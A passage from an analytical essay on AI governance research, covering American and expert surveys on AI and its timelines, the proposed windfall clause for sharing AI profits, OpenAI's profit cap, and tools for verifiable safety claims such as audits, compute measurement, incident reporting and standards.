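The ranking mostly reflects how likely people thought each problem was, because the importance scores hardly differ. The top four problems were all prominent in the news at the time. Importance ratings varied more by age than by problem. About each problem, 85 per cent of people over 73 said it was very important, compared with 40 per cent of those under 38.

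The strangest result is in the bottom row. People rated critical failures the least important problem of all, even though the description mentioned accidents that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe attribute this to people giving less weight to a danger they thought improbable. Yet the same people put its chance at 55 per cent on average, only five points below the chance they gave to AI acting against human values. Such a small difference cannot justify caring less about a disaster of that size. More probably, many people called almost everything very important without comparing the consequences.

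### An experiment on the arms race

The survey also tested whether a short news article could change people's minds about competition with China. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on systems for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Three other groups of about 500 people each read one further passage.

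The first passage argued that the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The second warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not control, leading to catastrophic accidents, and quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a third world war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also thought people could create AI for the good of the world.

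Everyone then responded to two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

| Extra passage | Agreed with investing more | Agreed with cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 46% |
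| Risk of war (Musk) | 46% | 50% |
| Risk of war (Hawking) | 50% | 51% |

Only the Musk passage had a clear effect, and only on attitudes to military investment. Zhang and Dafoe reported a 27 per cent fall in agreement, which makes the change sound much larger than it was. The figure appears to be the relative change in the average answer, which fell from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe called the decrease slight in their summary.

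Even this effect may be due to chance. The Hawking group read the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents and did not turn against military spending, so the warning alone cannot have been enough. The experiment also made six comparisons, testing three passages against the control group on two statements. If no passage had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one result that was statistically significant by the usual test.

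The appeal to stay ahead of China may have failed because people already believed most of it. In a separate question, 53 per cent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent of those asked about the United States rated American research that highly. Ding's index had put the United States well ahead of China.

The experiment could not show whether talk of a race makes people more hostile, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared, because the control group had also read that a race was beginning. But it showed that many people saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. In all four groups, people's answers about arming barely predicted their answers about cooperating.

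### When machines might outdo people

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median respondent gave this a 54 per cent chance of existing within ten years, 70 per cent within 20 and 88 per cent within 50.

People were less supportive of high-level machine intelligence than of AI in general, with 31 per cent supporting its development and 27 per cent opposing it. More expected it to be bad for humanity (34 per cent) than good (27 per cent), and 12 per cent chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Support was 25 per cent among women and 39 per cent among men. Zhang and Dafoe pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that mainly men worry about advanced AI.

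The 54 per cent is hard to take literally. At the start of the survey, people had estimated the chances of 15 global risks, each of which would seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Their average answers imply that about eight of these would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that many people had chosen answers near the middle of the scale. If so, the 54 per cent may partly reflect people having no idea. But people gave higher figures for later dates, so they did use the scale to some extent.

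### What AI researchers expected

Dafoe and Zhang had already helped to put a similar question to specialists. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of the research group AI Impacts ran that survey with Dafoe, Zhang and Owain Evans, according to the group's *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 (21 per cent) replied. The combined replies gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061.

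GovAI ran its own survey in 2019. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and received 524 responses, or 20 per cent. They could use only 296 of these for the forecasts, mainly because the other respondents had skipped the relevant questions. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

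The two dates are close even though the 2019 question described an easier goal. In 2016, machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whereas in 2019 they had only to beat the median worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks. Experts should expect the easier goal to be reached sooner, so either they had become more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the definition. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original question to 49 people who had answered it in 2016. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in so small a group the change could easily be due to chance.

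Other changes of wording had large effects. Researchers gave much earlier dates when asked for the year matching a given probability than when asked for the probability by a given year. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a worse inconsistency in the 2016 answers. The median wait for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years, but a question about automating all occupations, meant to be logically equivalent, produced a median of 120 years. Specialists were no more consistent than the public in their answers about such a distant event.

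In 2016 the researchers gave, on average, a 9 per cent chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad. This can't be compared directly with the 12 per cent of the public who chose that answer, because the first figure is a probability and the second is a share of people. A member of the public who chose "on balance good" might still have thought extinction quite possible.

### How the forecasts have fared

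Several of the 2016 forecasts were for particular tasks, which makes them easier to check. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported that researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. The translation date was about right for everyday texts in widely spoken languages. The essay date was too late, since chatbots could write competent school essays by the end of 2022. The truck date has not yet arrived.

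By 2019 researchers had noticed AI's progress in language. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than in the 2016 survey. But their forecast for high-level machine intelligence barely changed.

According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), that date was still 2060 in a 2022 survey but had moved to 2047 a year later. The date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier over the same period. The first forecast was probably never very well informed, since it barely changed for six years and then shifted by 13 years in one.

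The American public's ten-year forecast runs to mid-2028, so it is too early to judge. It looked naive beside the experts' forecast in 2019, but the experts have since moved towards it. That shift is a reason not to dismiss the public's view merely because specialists disagreed, though it doesn't show that the public knew something they did not, given how people used the probability scale. Dafoe's agenda depended only on the claim that experts did not rule out transformative AI within decades, which has held up much better than any particular date.

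### Opinions on an unfamiliar subject

Many of the people YouGov questioned did not know where they were already using AI. When Zhang and Dafoe asked which products used AI, without defining the term, 63 per cent chose virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36 per cent chose Google Search and 29 per cent Google Translate. Some people were probably not paying attention, since 38 per cent of those asked which products used robotics failed to select "social robots". People may also make up an opinion on the spot when a subject is this unfamiliar, and a different example or an earlier question can change it.

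YouGov drew its sample from an online panel of people who had signed up to take surveys and may be more comfortable with technology than other people. Weighting can correct for this only if comfort with technology is related to characteristics such as age or education. About 10 per cent of the sample reported a degree in computer science or engineering, which seems high. But even if the true share were half that, overall support for AI would fall by less than one percentage point. Zhang and Dafoe fairly called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive". The large gaps, such as those between income groups, are much more reliable than the exact percentages.

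### Opinion since 2018

Far more Americans have now knowingly used AI, and many are uneasy about how fast it is developing. In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published a survey in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

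This does not mean that opposition has tripled from 22 per cent in 2018, because a person can support developing AI and still want it to go more slowly. That September, the heads of several AI companies said they held both views.

The two surveys match most closely on control. In 2018, 82 per cent wanted AI to be carefully managed. In 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The later question is more demanding because it names the government and measures strength of feeling, so opinion could have hardened even though the percentages are similar.

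Job losses may have become a bigger worry since 2018, when they ranked sixth of 13 concerns. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. However, the two surveys offered different lists of concerns, so their rankings are not comparable.

Zhang and Dafoe had run into the same difficulty when they updated a question from older surveys. The share of Americans who thought automation would create more jobs than it eliminated was 12 points lower than in 2003. But in the older surveys, interviewers had asked about "computers and factory automation", and they had asked by telephone.

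Pollsters get better evidence of change by repeating a question in the same words. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, after chatbots became popular, and was 50 per cent in 2025. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of the risks and benefits and no sharp partisan split, much as it had in 2022. Concern therefore seems to have grown mainly around 2023. These surveys came too early to show any effect of the accidents and calls for a slowdown in 2026.

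Americans also still seem to doubt that their government can handle AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's performance on the issue, and that few people thought either party had an advantage. Zhang and Dafoe measured confidence in the federal government, which is different from approval of one president. They published their full questionnaire, so a pollster could ask the 2018 questions again to find out how much has changed.

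## The windfall clause

GovAI looked for a way companies could help protect workers from AI without waiting for a government to act. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extremely large. They used 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as a rough threshold for a windfall. They found no company that had ever earned that much.

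Their co-authors were Flynn, Garfinkel, Leung and Dafoe. OpenAI was among the report's funders, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address in it.

The report is about a world in which AI can do nearly any job better than a person. Less of a company's income would then go to its workers and more to its owners, who are already a fairly small and wealthy group. AI might also favour a few giant firms, because a system trained for one task can help with others and extra copies cost very little. People who lost their jobs could vote to tax such a firm only if they lived in its home country. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this outcome likely enough to prepare for, though they did not predict it.

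### Why a firm would have to sign early

A company gives up very little by signing the clause while a windfall is distant and unlikely. Signing becomes more expensive as its prospects improve, and a company that expected a windfall soon would give up a great deal and would probably refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Under their schedule, the firm would owe $488 billion a year. They discounted the payments at 10 per cent a year, which made the whole series worth $65 billion in 2019. With a 1 per cent chance of owing that sum, the firm's expected cost was $649 million. They compared this with the $414 million in cash that the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because the $649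 million covers every future year and the donation covered only one.

But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a discount of 5 per cent, the same method gives about $12 billion. For a firm with a 10 per cent chance of earning those profits starting in five years, it gives about $288 billion even at the original discount.

In return, a signatory might gain goodwill with customers, recruits and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than those with a poor one. They also thought that a government would be less likely to seize or heavily tax a firm that had already promised to share. A mining company in the Belgian Congo set a partial precedent after making huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation,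 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

### The schedule and two examples

The amount owed would rise in brackets, like an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offered these figures as an illustration, not a finished proposal:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share owed of the profit within that bracket |
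|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm's profit before tax equals 2 per cent of world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of the next 0.9 per cent and a fifth of the remaining 1 per cent:

(0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209 per cent of world product.

A firm whose profit equalled 2 per cent of world product would owe a little over 10 per cent of that profit. If world product were $120 trillion, the firm would earn $2.4 trillion and owe about $251 billion.

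Real companies are still far from this. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly net income of $65.3 billion. At that rate it would earn $261 billion a year, about 0.22 per cent of $120 trillion. If Nvidia had signed, it would owe 1 per cent of everything above $120 billion, or roughly $1.4 billion, and slightly more if the calculation used pre-tax profit. Its profit would have to grow more than fourfold to reach the 20 per cent bracket. Still, in 2018 Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to owe anything.

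The schedule is probably too mild for its purpose. The hypothetical firm's $488 billion in 2060 would come to about $49 for each of 10 billion people. The total could pay for a great many malaria nets, but $49 a year could not replace the wages of people who lost their jobs to AI.

### Directors' duties to shareholders

Directors must act in their company's interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop them from giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focused on the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. Delaware allows companies to give to charity, and its courts seldom second-guess directors' business decisions. But a gift must be reasonable, and judges have used the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which was 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide. The firm in the first example would already be slightly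 over that limit.

O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compared it to stock options, such as those Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had been valued earlier that year at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay at so small a company, but nobody could have known in 2005 that they would be worth so much. They also expected shareholders to have only about three years after the signing to sue, and judges to be reluctant to take the money away from recipients who had done nothing wrong.

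This argument is sound for a firm that is unlikely to earn a windfall, but it weakens as the windfall becomes more likely, because the directors must then show that goodwill is worth billions. Some AI companies can make the case more easily. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Anthropic's founding documents, which commit it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh that aim against shareholders' returns.

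### Evasion and broken promises

A firm that owed money under the clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues had good answers to the simplest forms of evasion. Moving profits to a subsidiary would fail if the clause counted the profits of the whole group. Paying everything out as dividends first would be illegal, since a company must allow for its debts before it pays shareholders.

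Selling the technology to a firm that has not signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that the sale price would count as profit, so the clause would apply to it. This works only if the buyer pays what the technology is worth. An early sale, before anyone could prove the technology's value, might bring in too little to reach the higher brackets.

Jan Leike, a former FHI researcher, doubted that any drafting could be good enough. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined lawyers spending $10 million on a contract to protect $10 trillion. The firm could afford to spend a million times as much on escaping it. In McDonald's libel suit against two British campaigners, a famously unequal case, one side outspent the other by a factor of less than a thousand. Leike admitted he had made up his figures, and they are too high for the schedule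 above. A firm earning $11 trillion in a $100 trillion economy would owe about $2.3 trillion. A reader also replied that each extra dollar spent on lawyers achieves less than the one before. But to save $2.3 trillion a year, a firm could afford to try to influence lawmakers as well as judges.

John Bridge, then a law student, argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that under English law a firm might not need a loophole, because it could break the contract before the windfall arrived. A court would base damages on the chance that the money would have come, and would award nothing if it thought that chance was "remote speculation". Suppose a firm has a 20 per cent chance of owing $500 billion, which makes its promise worth $100 billion. If a sceptical judge put the chance at 1 per cent, the damages would be $5 billion, and the firm would save $95 billion on average.

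Bridge suggested that a panel of experts, not a judge, should estimate the damages. He also preferred a promise of shares to one of cash, because a court is more likely to make a firm hand over something that money cannot replace. He considered none of his remedies foolproof. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested measures such as making the firm pay the other side's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in court.

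### Agreements that survive upheaval

O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* addressed the wider problem of how to write a contract now for a world that advanced AI has transformed. It distinguished three difficulties. The first is not knowing which of several known outcomes will happen, as with a coin toss. The second is not knowing what the possible outcomes are, as with rolling a hidden die that has an unknown number of sides. The third is not knowing what an outcome that is sure to happen will be like, as with someone who is certain to be sent to Uzbekistan but has never been there. A contract can specify what happens under each known possibility, but it cannot do this for outcomes that nobody has thought of.

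O'Keefe's solution was for the parties to agree in advance to follow certain decisions that someone will make later, when more is known. Contract law already has several ways to do this. An option lets one side wait before accepting an offer. Courts excuse a party when an unexpected event destroys a basic assumption of the deal, but not just because the deal has become more expensive. A shipowner who has agreed to take wheat from Texas to Iran must still do so if the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 to 13,000 miles. A firm could hardly use this excuse to escape a windfall clause, since an extraordinary profit is the event the contract provides for.

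The parties can also agree on a general standard, such as using their "best efforts", and leave the details until later. This is risky if nobody can measure the standard. An American court upheld a promise to market books with professional skill because it could compare the promise with known practices in publishing. Another court refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal. A clause that only required a firm to benefit humanity might fail for the same reason.

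Renegotiation, another of O'Keefe's tools, would be dangerous here because the firm would be far stronger than when it signed. He suggested that the contract could make the stronger side pay heavily if the talks failed. The last tool, a decision by an outside expert or arbitrator, fits the windfall clause best. It could settle how much a firm owes, or whether a later tax is good enough to replace the clause. All five tools work only if the firm obeys the courts, and O'Keefe and colleagues admitted that their project could not guarantee that it would.

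### Private giving or taxes

The 2020 report left open who would spend the money but sketched three possibilities. Experts could make grants to the most cost-effective projects for human welfare, a trust could hold the money with every living person as an equal beneficiary, or the money could fund uses of AI that advance the United Nations' development goals. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted safeguards such as outside reviews, and perhaps elections for some of the people in charge.

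In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the pseudonymous writer Larks argued that a chief executive would end up directing the money. A founder who owns 10 per cent of a company can normally spend 10 per cent of its profits. If half the profits went to good causes of the founder's choice, the founder would control 5 per cent for private use and another 50 per cent for philanthropy, which can include a good deal of politics. A commenter objected that in all three sketches the money goes to a body outside the firm. Larks replied that management would probably still have a large say in how that body was set up. The objection is fair to the report, but Larks's guess about how companies would behave is the better one. The obvious remedy is to name the recipients in the contract.

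Taxation would avoid much of this. Elected governments have a better claim to spend the money and more power to collect it. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted both points and said the clause should not stand in the way of a tax. Their practical case for the clause was that supporters need to persuade only a few firms, not a majority of voters, and that the money can cross borders, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise presents the clause as a middle way where taxes might not be enough.

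The clause could also conflict with taxation, because it applies to profit before tax and American law limits how much giving a company can deduct. If a government taxed AI profits at 60 per cent, a firm in the clause's top bracket could owe 110 per cent of each extra dollar in tax and donations combined. Larks, who noticed the problem, thought it minor because the drafters could define profit after tax instead.

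### Whether sharing would slow a race

In FHI's race model, developers cut back on safety because they would much rather win than let a rival win. Requiring the winner to share the prize makes losing less painful, which weakens this incentive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models a promise to share that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Antitrust law would have to allow such an agreement.

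In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2 and enmity was 0.5, so the leader chose a safety level of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the winner gives away half the prize to causes that all the firms value as much as their own success, a loser minds only the half that the winner keeps. Enmity falls to 0.25 and safety doubles to 0.8. The modellers found that firms would often gain by joining such an agreement, especially when the race was dangerous.

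The actual schedule would do much less. A firm with profits of 2 per cent of world product would give away about a tenth of them, which would raise safety only from 0.4 to 0.44. The result also depends on rivals liking the causes. Larks feared that rivals would hate them, because executives would rather see a competitor's shareholders get rich than see the competitor spend a fortune on politics. If rivals' enmity towards the donated half were 0.8, their average enmity would rise to 0.65 and the leader's safety would fall to about 0.31. So a windfall clause could slow a race or speed it up, depending on who spends the money.

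The clause could also drive investors towards firms that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that signatories pay in shares, so that they could still promise new investors first claim on their profits. They added that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating bad incentives.

### OpenAI's profit cap

The nearest thing to a windfall clause at a leading AI company came before the report. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a non-profit, created a company that could take investment but limited investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million stake earned $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the non-profit $2 billion.

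OpenAI dropped the cap before anyone reached it. In May 2025 Sam Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many good ones. Investors had also made part of their funding conditional on a change. That October OpenAI switched to ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of them, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

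O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that firms would resist such promises once large profits looked likely, and this is largely what happened. But the public also gained something, because the foundation gave up its claim to everything above the cap in return for a stake that has value even without a windfall. Ignoring tax, 26 per cent of a company's profits is more than the illustrative clause would take until those profits passed about 13 per cent of world product. However, the stake will shrink if OpenAI issues more shares, and the foundation decides for itself what counts as benefiting humanity.

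### Later offers

The Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, started its AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative in 2020. Katya Klinova, who led it, had commented on a draft of the windfall report. Unlike the report, the initiative dealt mainly with jobs. In guidelines published in 2023, it asks developers to consider how a system will affect the number and quality of jobs while they can still change the system. If that worked, there would be less need to compensate people afterwards.

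By 2025 AI executives were making proposals of their own. In May of that year Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax", which would give the government perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model. Unlike the windfall clause, the tax would bring in money immediately, whether or not the company made a profit.

The offers became larger in 2026, as the companies prepared to sell shares to the public and came under more political pressure. In July President Trump hinted that AI firms might make a "contribution" to the public, but gave few details (Chow 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini 2026) lists several other ideas. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5 per cent stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to tax the largest AI firms in stock. In October Elon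 Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America.

The day before Musk's promise, Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, if its stockholders approved. The company was valued at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake might be worth about $50 billion. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund will be part of the company and will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns. That rules out some of what Larks feared, but Anthropic has said little about who will choose the recipients.

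No AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues had also considered a public fund that would own AI shares, but expected firms to like it less than the clause because it would cost them money immediately. In 2026 the companies offered shares anyway. Giving up shares may be cheaper for a company that expects to become enormous. Leaving tax aside again, a 5 per cent stake costs more than the clause while profits are below about 1.3 per cent of world product, and less above that.

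The newer ideas also tend not to extend to people in other countries. The girl in Azerbaijan in Bostrom and colleagues' fairness argument would get nothing from Musk's shares and would have no direct claim on a stake held by the American government.

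## Verifiable claims, standards and impact statements

A windfall clause is fairly easy to check because a large company's profits appear in its accounts, but safety promises are much harder. By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, and outsiders had little way of knowing whether the organisations followed them.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) sets out ways to supply the missing evidence. OpenAI staff led the work, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop. GovAI counted three of its researchers and six of its affiliates among the 59 authors, so GovAI deserves only a small part of the credit.

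The authors wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, meaning statements that evidence could support or refute. "We take safety seriously" would fail this test. "Outside experts spent 500 hours trying to make this model help with a cyberattack" would pass. The report recommended ten tools:

| Kind | Tools |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Outside audits; red teaming; rewards for outsiders who find bias or safety problems; shared reports of incidents |
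| Software | Records of how developers built and tested a system; research into why models give the answers they do; methods that protect private data |
| Hardware | Secure chips; precise measurement of computing power; more computing power for academics who want to check companies' results |

### Audits and computing power

Some evidence for a safety claim may contain trade secrets, personal data or details that would help criminals. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed that developers show this material to an independent auditor under secure conditions. The auditor would judge whether the developer's claims were accurate and could publish the verdict without revealing the sensitive material.

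A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested that auditors might be kept honest by the need to protect their reputations, as accounting firms are. But credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect when they gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The report also discussed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the required level of safety and private firms compete to design and run the checks. This has the same weakness unless the government punishes firms that pass unsafe systems. The report left the question of funding open and recommended a task force to study it.

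Outside testing of AI models is common in 2026. National institutes do it, and the European Union, in its code of practice for the most advanced models, asks developers to bring in independent evaluators. Most of this testing falls short of an audit, because evaluators test what a model can do and seldom check what the company says about its own conduct. Amodei has promised to give evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which would come much closer to an audit. The clearest link to the 2020 report is Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and in January 2026 launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of leading developers.

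Measuring computing power could help an auditor find work that a company has not mentioned. A company with 10,000 AI chips, for example, has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days. If it reports using 600,000 chip-days to train the model under audit, the auditor can ask about the other 300,000. The chips may have been idle, serving customers, or training a second model that nobody outside the company knew about.

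Computing power is harder to measure in practice. Chips can calculate at different levels of precision, and an 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one, so a simple count of operations can mislead. A developer may also start from an existing model and leave out the computing power used to make it. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked only that one or more laboratories measure a single project in great detail, and did not want to make such reporting compulsory for everyone.

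The European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations has since required developers to make rougher estimates of training compute, though it is not meant to find hidden projects. The report probably had little influence on this requirement, since Dafoe's agenda had already called for such measurements.

### Structured transparency

An auditor may need an answer that depends on secret information without needing to see the information itself. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues described in general terms how to arrange this in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). They used the term *structured transparency* for systems that allow data to serve a useful purpose while preventing other uses of the same data. Drexler, the FHI engineer, suggested the name.

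Three problems make this difficult. Anyone who receives information can copy it. Useful facts often come bundled with private ones, as when a person shows a whole driving licence to prove their age. Whoever supervises the use of the data may need supervising too.

Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the idea to Covid-19 contact-tracing apps in a *Washington Post* article. In the more private kind of app, phones that come near each other exchange random codes. If one owner tests positive, that phone publishes its codes, and every other phone checks privately whether it has received any of them. The health service can warn people without learning who met whom. It can also give patients a password after a positive test, so pranksters cannot raise false alarms. The privacy protection is imperfect, because someone who receives a warning after meeting only one person that week can guess who was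 ill.

The same approach could help with testing AI. An evaluator may have questions about biological weapons that it does not want to reveal to a company, and the company may not want to hand over its model. A secure chip could run the questions on the model and release only the score. In 2020 this protection was available on ordinary processors but not on specialised AI chips. Nvidia has since added it, starting with the H100, announced in 2022. The company had a commercial reason, because customers such as banks want to rent computers without exposing their data.

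In 2022 OpenMined, the open-source group that Trask founded, joined Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of New Zealand and the United States in a project to let outsiders study recommendation algorithms without seeing users' private data. Leading AI companies still rely mostly on contracts and trust when they give evaluators access, whereas structured transparency is meant to reduce the need for trust.

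### Incident reports and antitrust law

A company that reports a dangerous failure embarrasses only itself, but its rivals can also learn from the report. Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral organisation could collect reports in confidence and remove the companies' names. The Partnership on AI had already begun a database of incidents, but its volunteers and contractors could use only public cases.

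Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The 2020 report suggested that voluntary reporting might one day inform such laws. But aviation and cybersecurity had reporting systems long before AI did, so the resemblance is weak evidence that lawmakers took the idea from the report.

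Rivals that share information or agree on precautions also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. O'Keefe wrote two papers on this in 2020. One used American history to study how national security might affect antitrust decisions about AI, according to GovAI's summary. The break-up of the telephone company AT&T shows that a strategically important company cannot count on special treatment. In 1981 the defence secretary urged the Justice Department to drop its case against AT&T because the network was vital to defence, but the department continued, and AT&T agreed to the break-up the next year.

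O'Keefe's other paper, *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation*, examined how the industry could regulate itself without breaking antitrust law. Good intentions do not exempt an agreement between competitors from that law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. By that reasoning, AI companies could defend sharing test methods much more easily than a joint promise to delay their products.

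Leading developers have shared safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. They have not solved the harder problem, and Amodei was still asking for the government's help with it in 2026. O'Keefe worked at OpenAI when he wrote the papers, so the company could easily have drawn on them, but his employment there does not show that it did.

### International standards

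Auditors need standards to compare a company's conduct with, and Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that existing standards bodies could provide them. ISO and the IEC have jointly published some 3,000 information technology standards, including the JPEG image format. National committees take part and nominate experts to draft the text. The IEEE, an engineers' association known for the Wi-Fi standard, lets individuals join most of its AI groups directly. Both processes seek broad agreement among members but do not require unanimity.

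Companies follow some standards without enforcement because doing so is in their interest. Phone manufacturers, for example, use a common design because a phone that cannot call other phones is nearly useless. But a factory saves money by ignoring pollution rules, since much of the harm falls on others, so environmental standards need inspections and some reward for passing them. ISO's environmental standard had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, although certification could cost over $100,000 per site. Cihon acknowledged that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expected AI standards to be only a partial solution too.

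Standards are usually voluntary, but they spread in several ways. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use suitable international standards in their product regulations. Governments write standards into laws and purchasing contracts, and multinational companies require their suppliers to follow them. A company that must obey a strict rule at home may also want its foreign rivals to face the same rule. After the United States regulated chemicals that damage the ozone layer, DuPont lobbied for a worldwide ban.

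None of this helps much with basic research, which is far from producing anything to sell. Cihon thought a standard for doing such research safely was unlikely to appear unless AI researchers pushed for it. Yet of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into ISO's work on AI, and none sat on the British one. The laboratories that worried most about advanced AI were leaving the drafting to people with other priorities. Their participation would also have carried a risk, since companies that help write a standard can make it easy for themselves to meet.

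AI standards are in use in 2026. ISO and the IEC published one for managing AI within an organisation in December 2023, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification. The standard covers how a company runs its processes, not how dangerous a model may be. In Europe, companies that follow official standards for high-risk AI will be presumed to comply with the law. But the standards bodies missed their deadline, which is partly why the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules.

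Cihon's influence on any of this is hard to establish. ISO's committee was already at work when he wrote. According to GovAI, he also led a joint submission to the US government on the subject. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) cites his report for the point that standards bodies had concentrated on market efficiency and ethics. The citation shows that policy researchers were still using his report five years later, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to draft a standard.

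### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference tried to influence basic research directly by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. The idea did not come from GovAI, as Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had called for something similar in 2018. But GovAI researchers and their colleagues wrote a guide for authors, which received over 14,000 views, compared with about 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference.

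*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), which shares several authors with the guide, then assessed the rule. It argued that researchers were well placed to foresee the uses and technical limits of their own work, which might give regulators an earlier warning. But few computer scientists are trained to predict social effects, and authors have an incentive to mention only minor risks. NeurIPS authors also wrote the statement only after finishing the research, whereas a university ethics board reviews a project before it starts.

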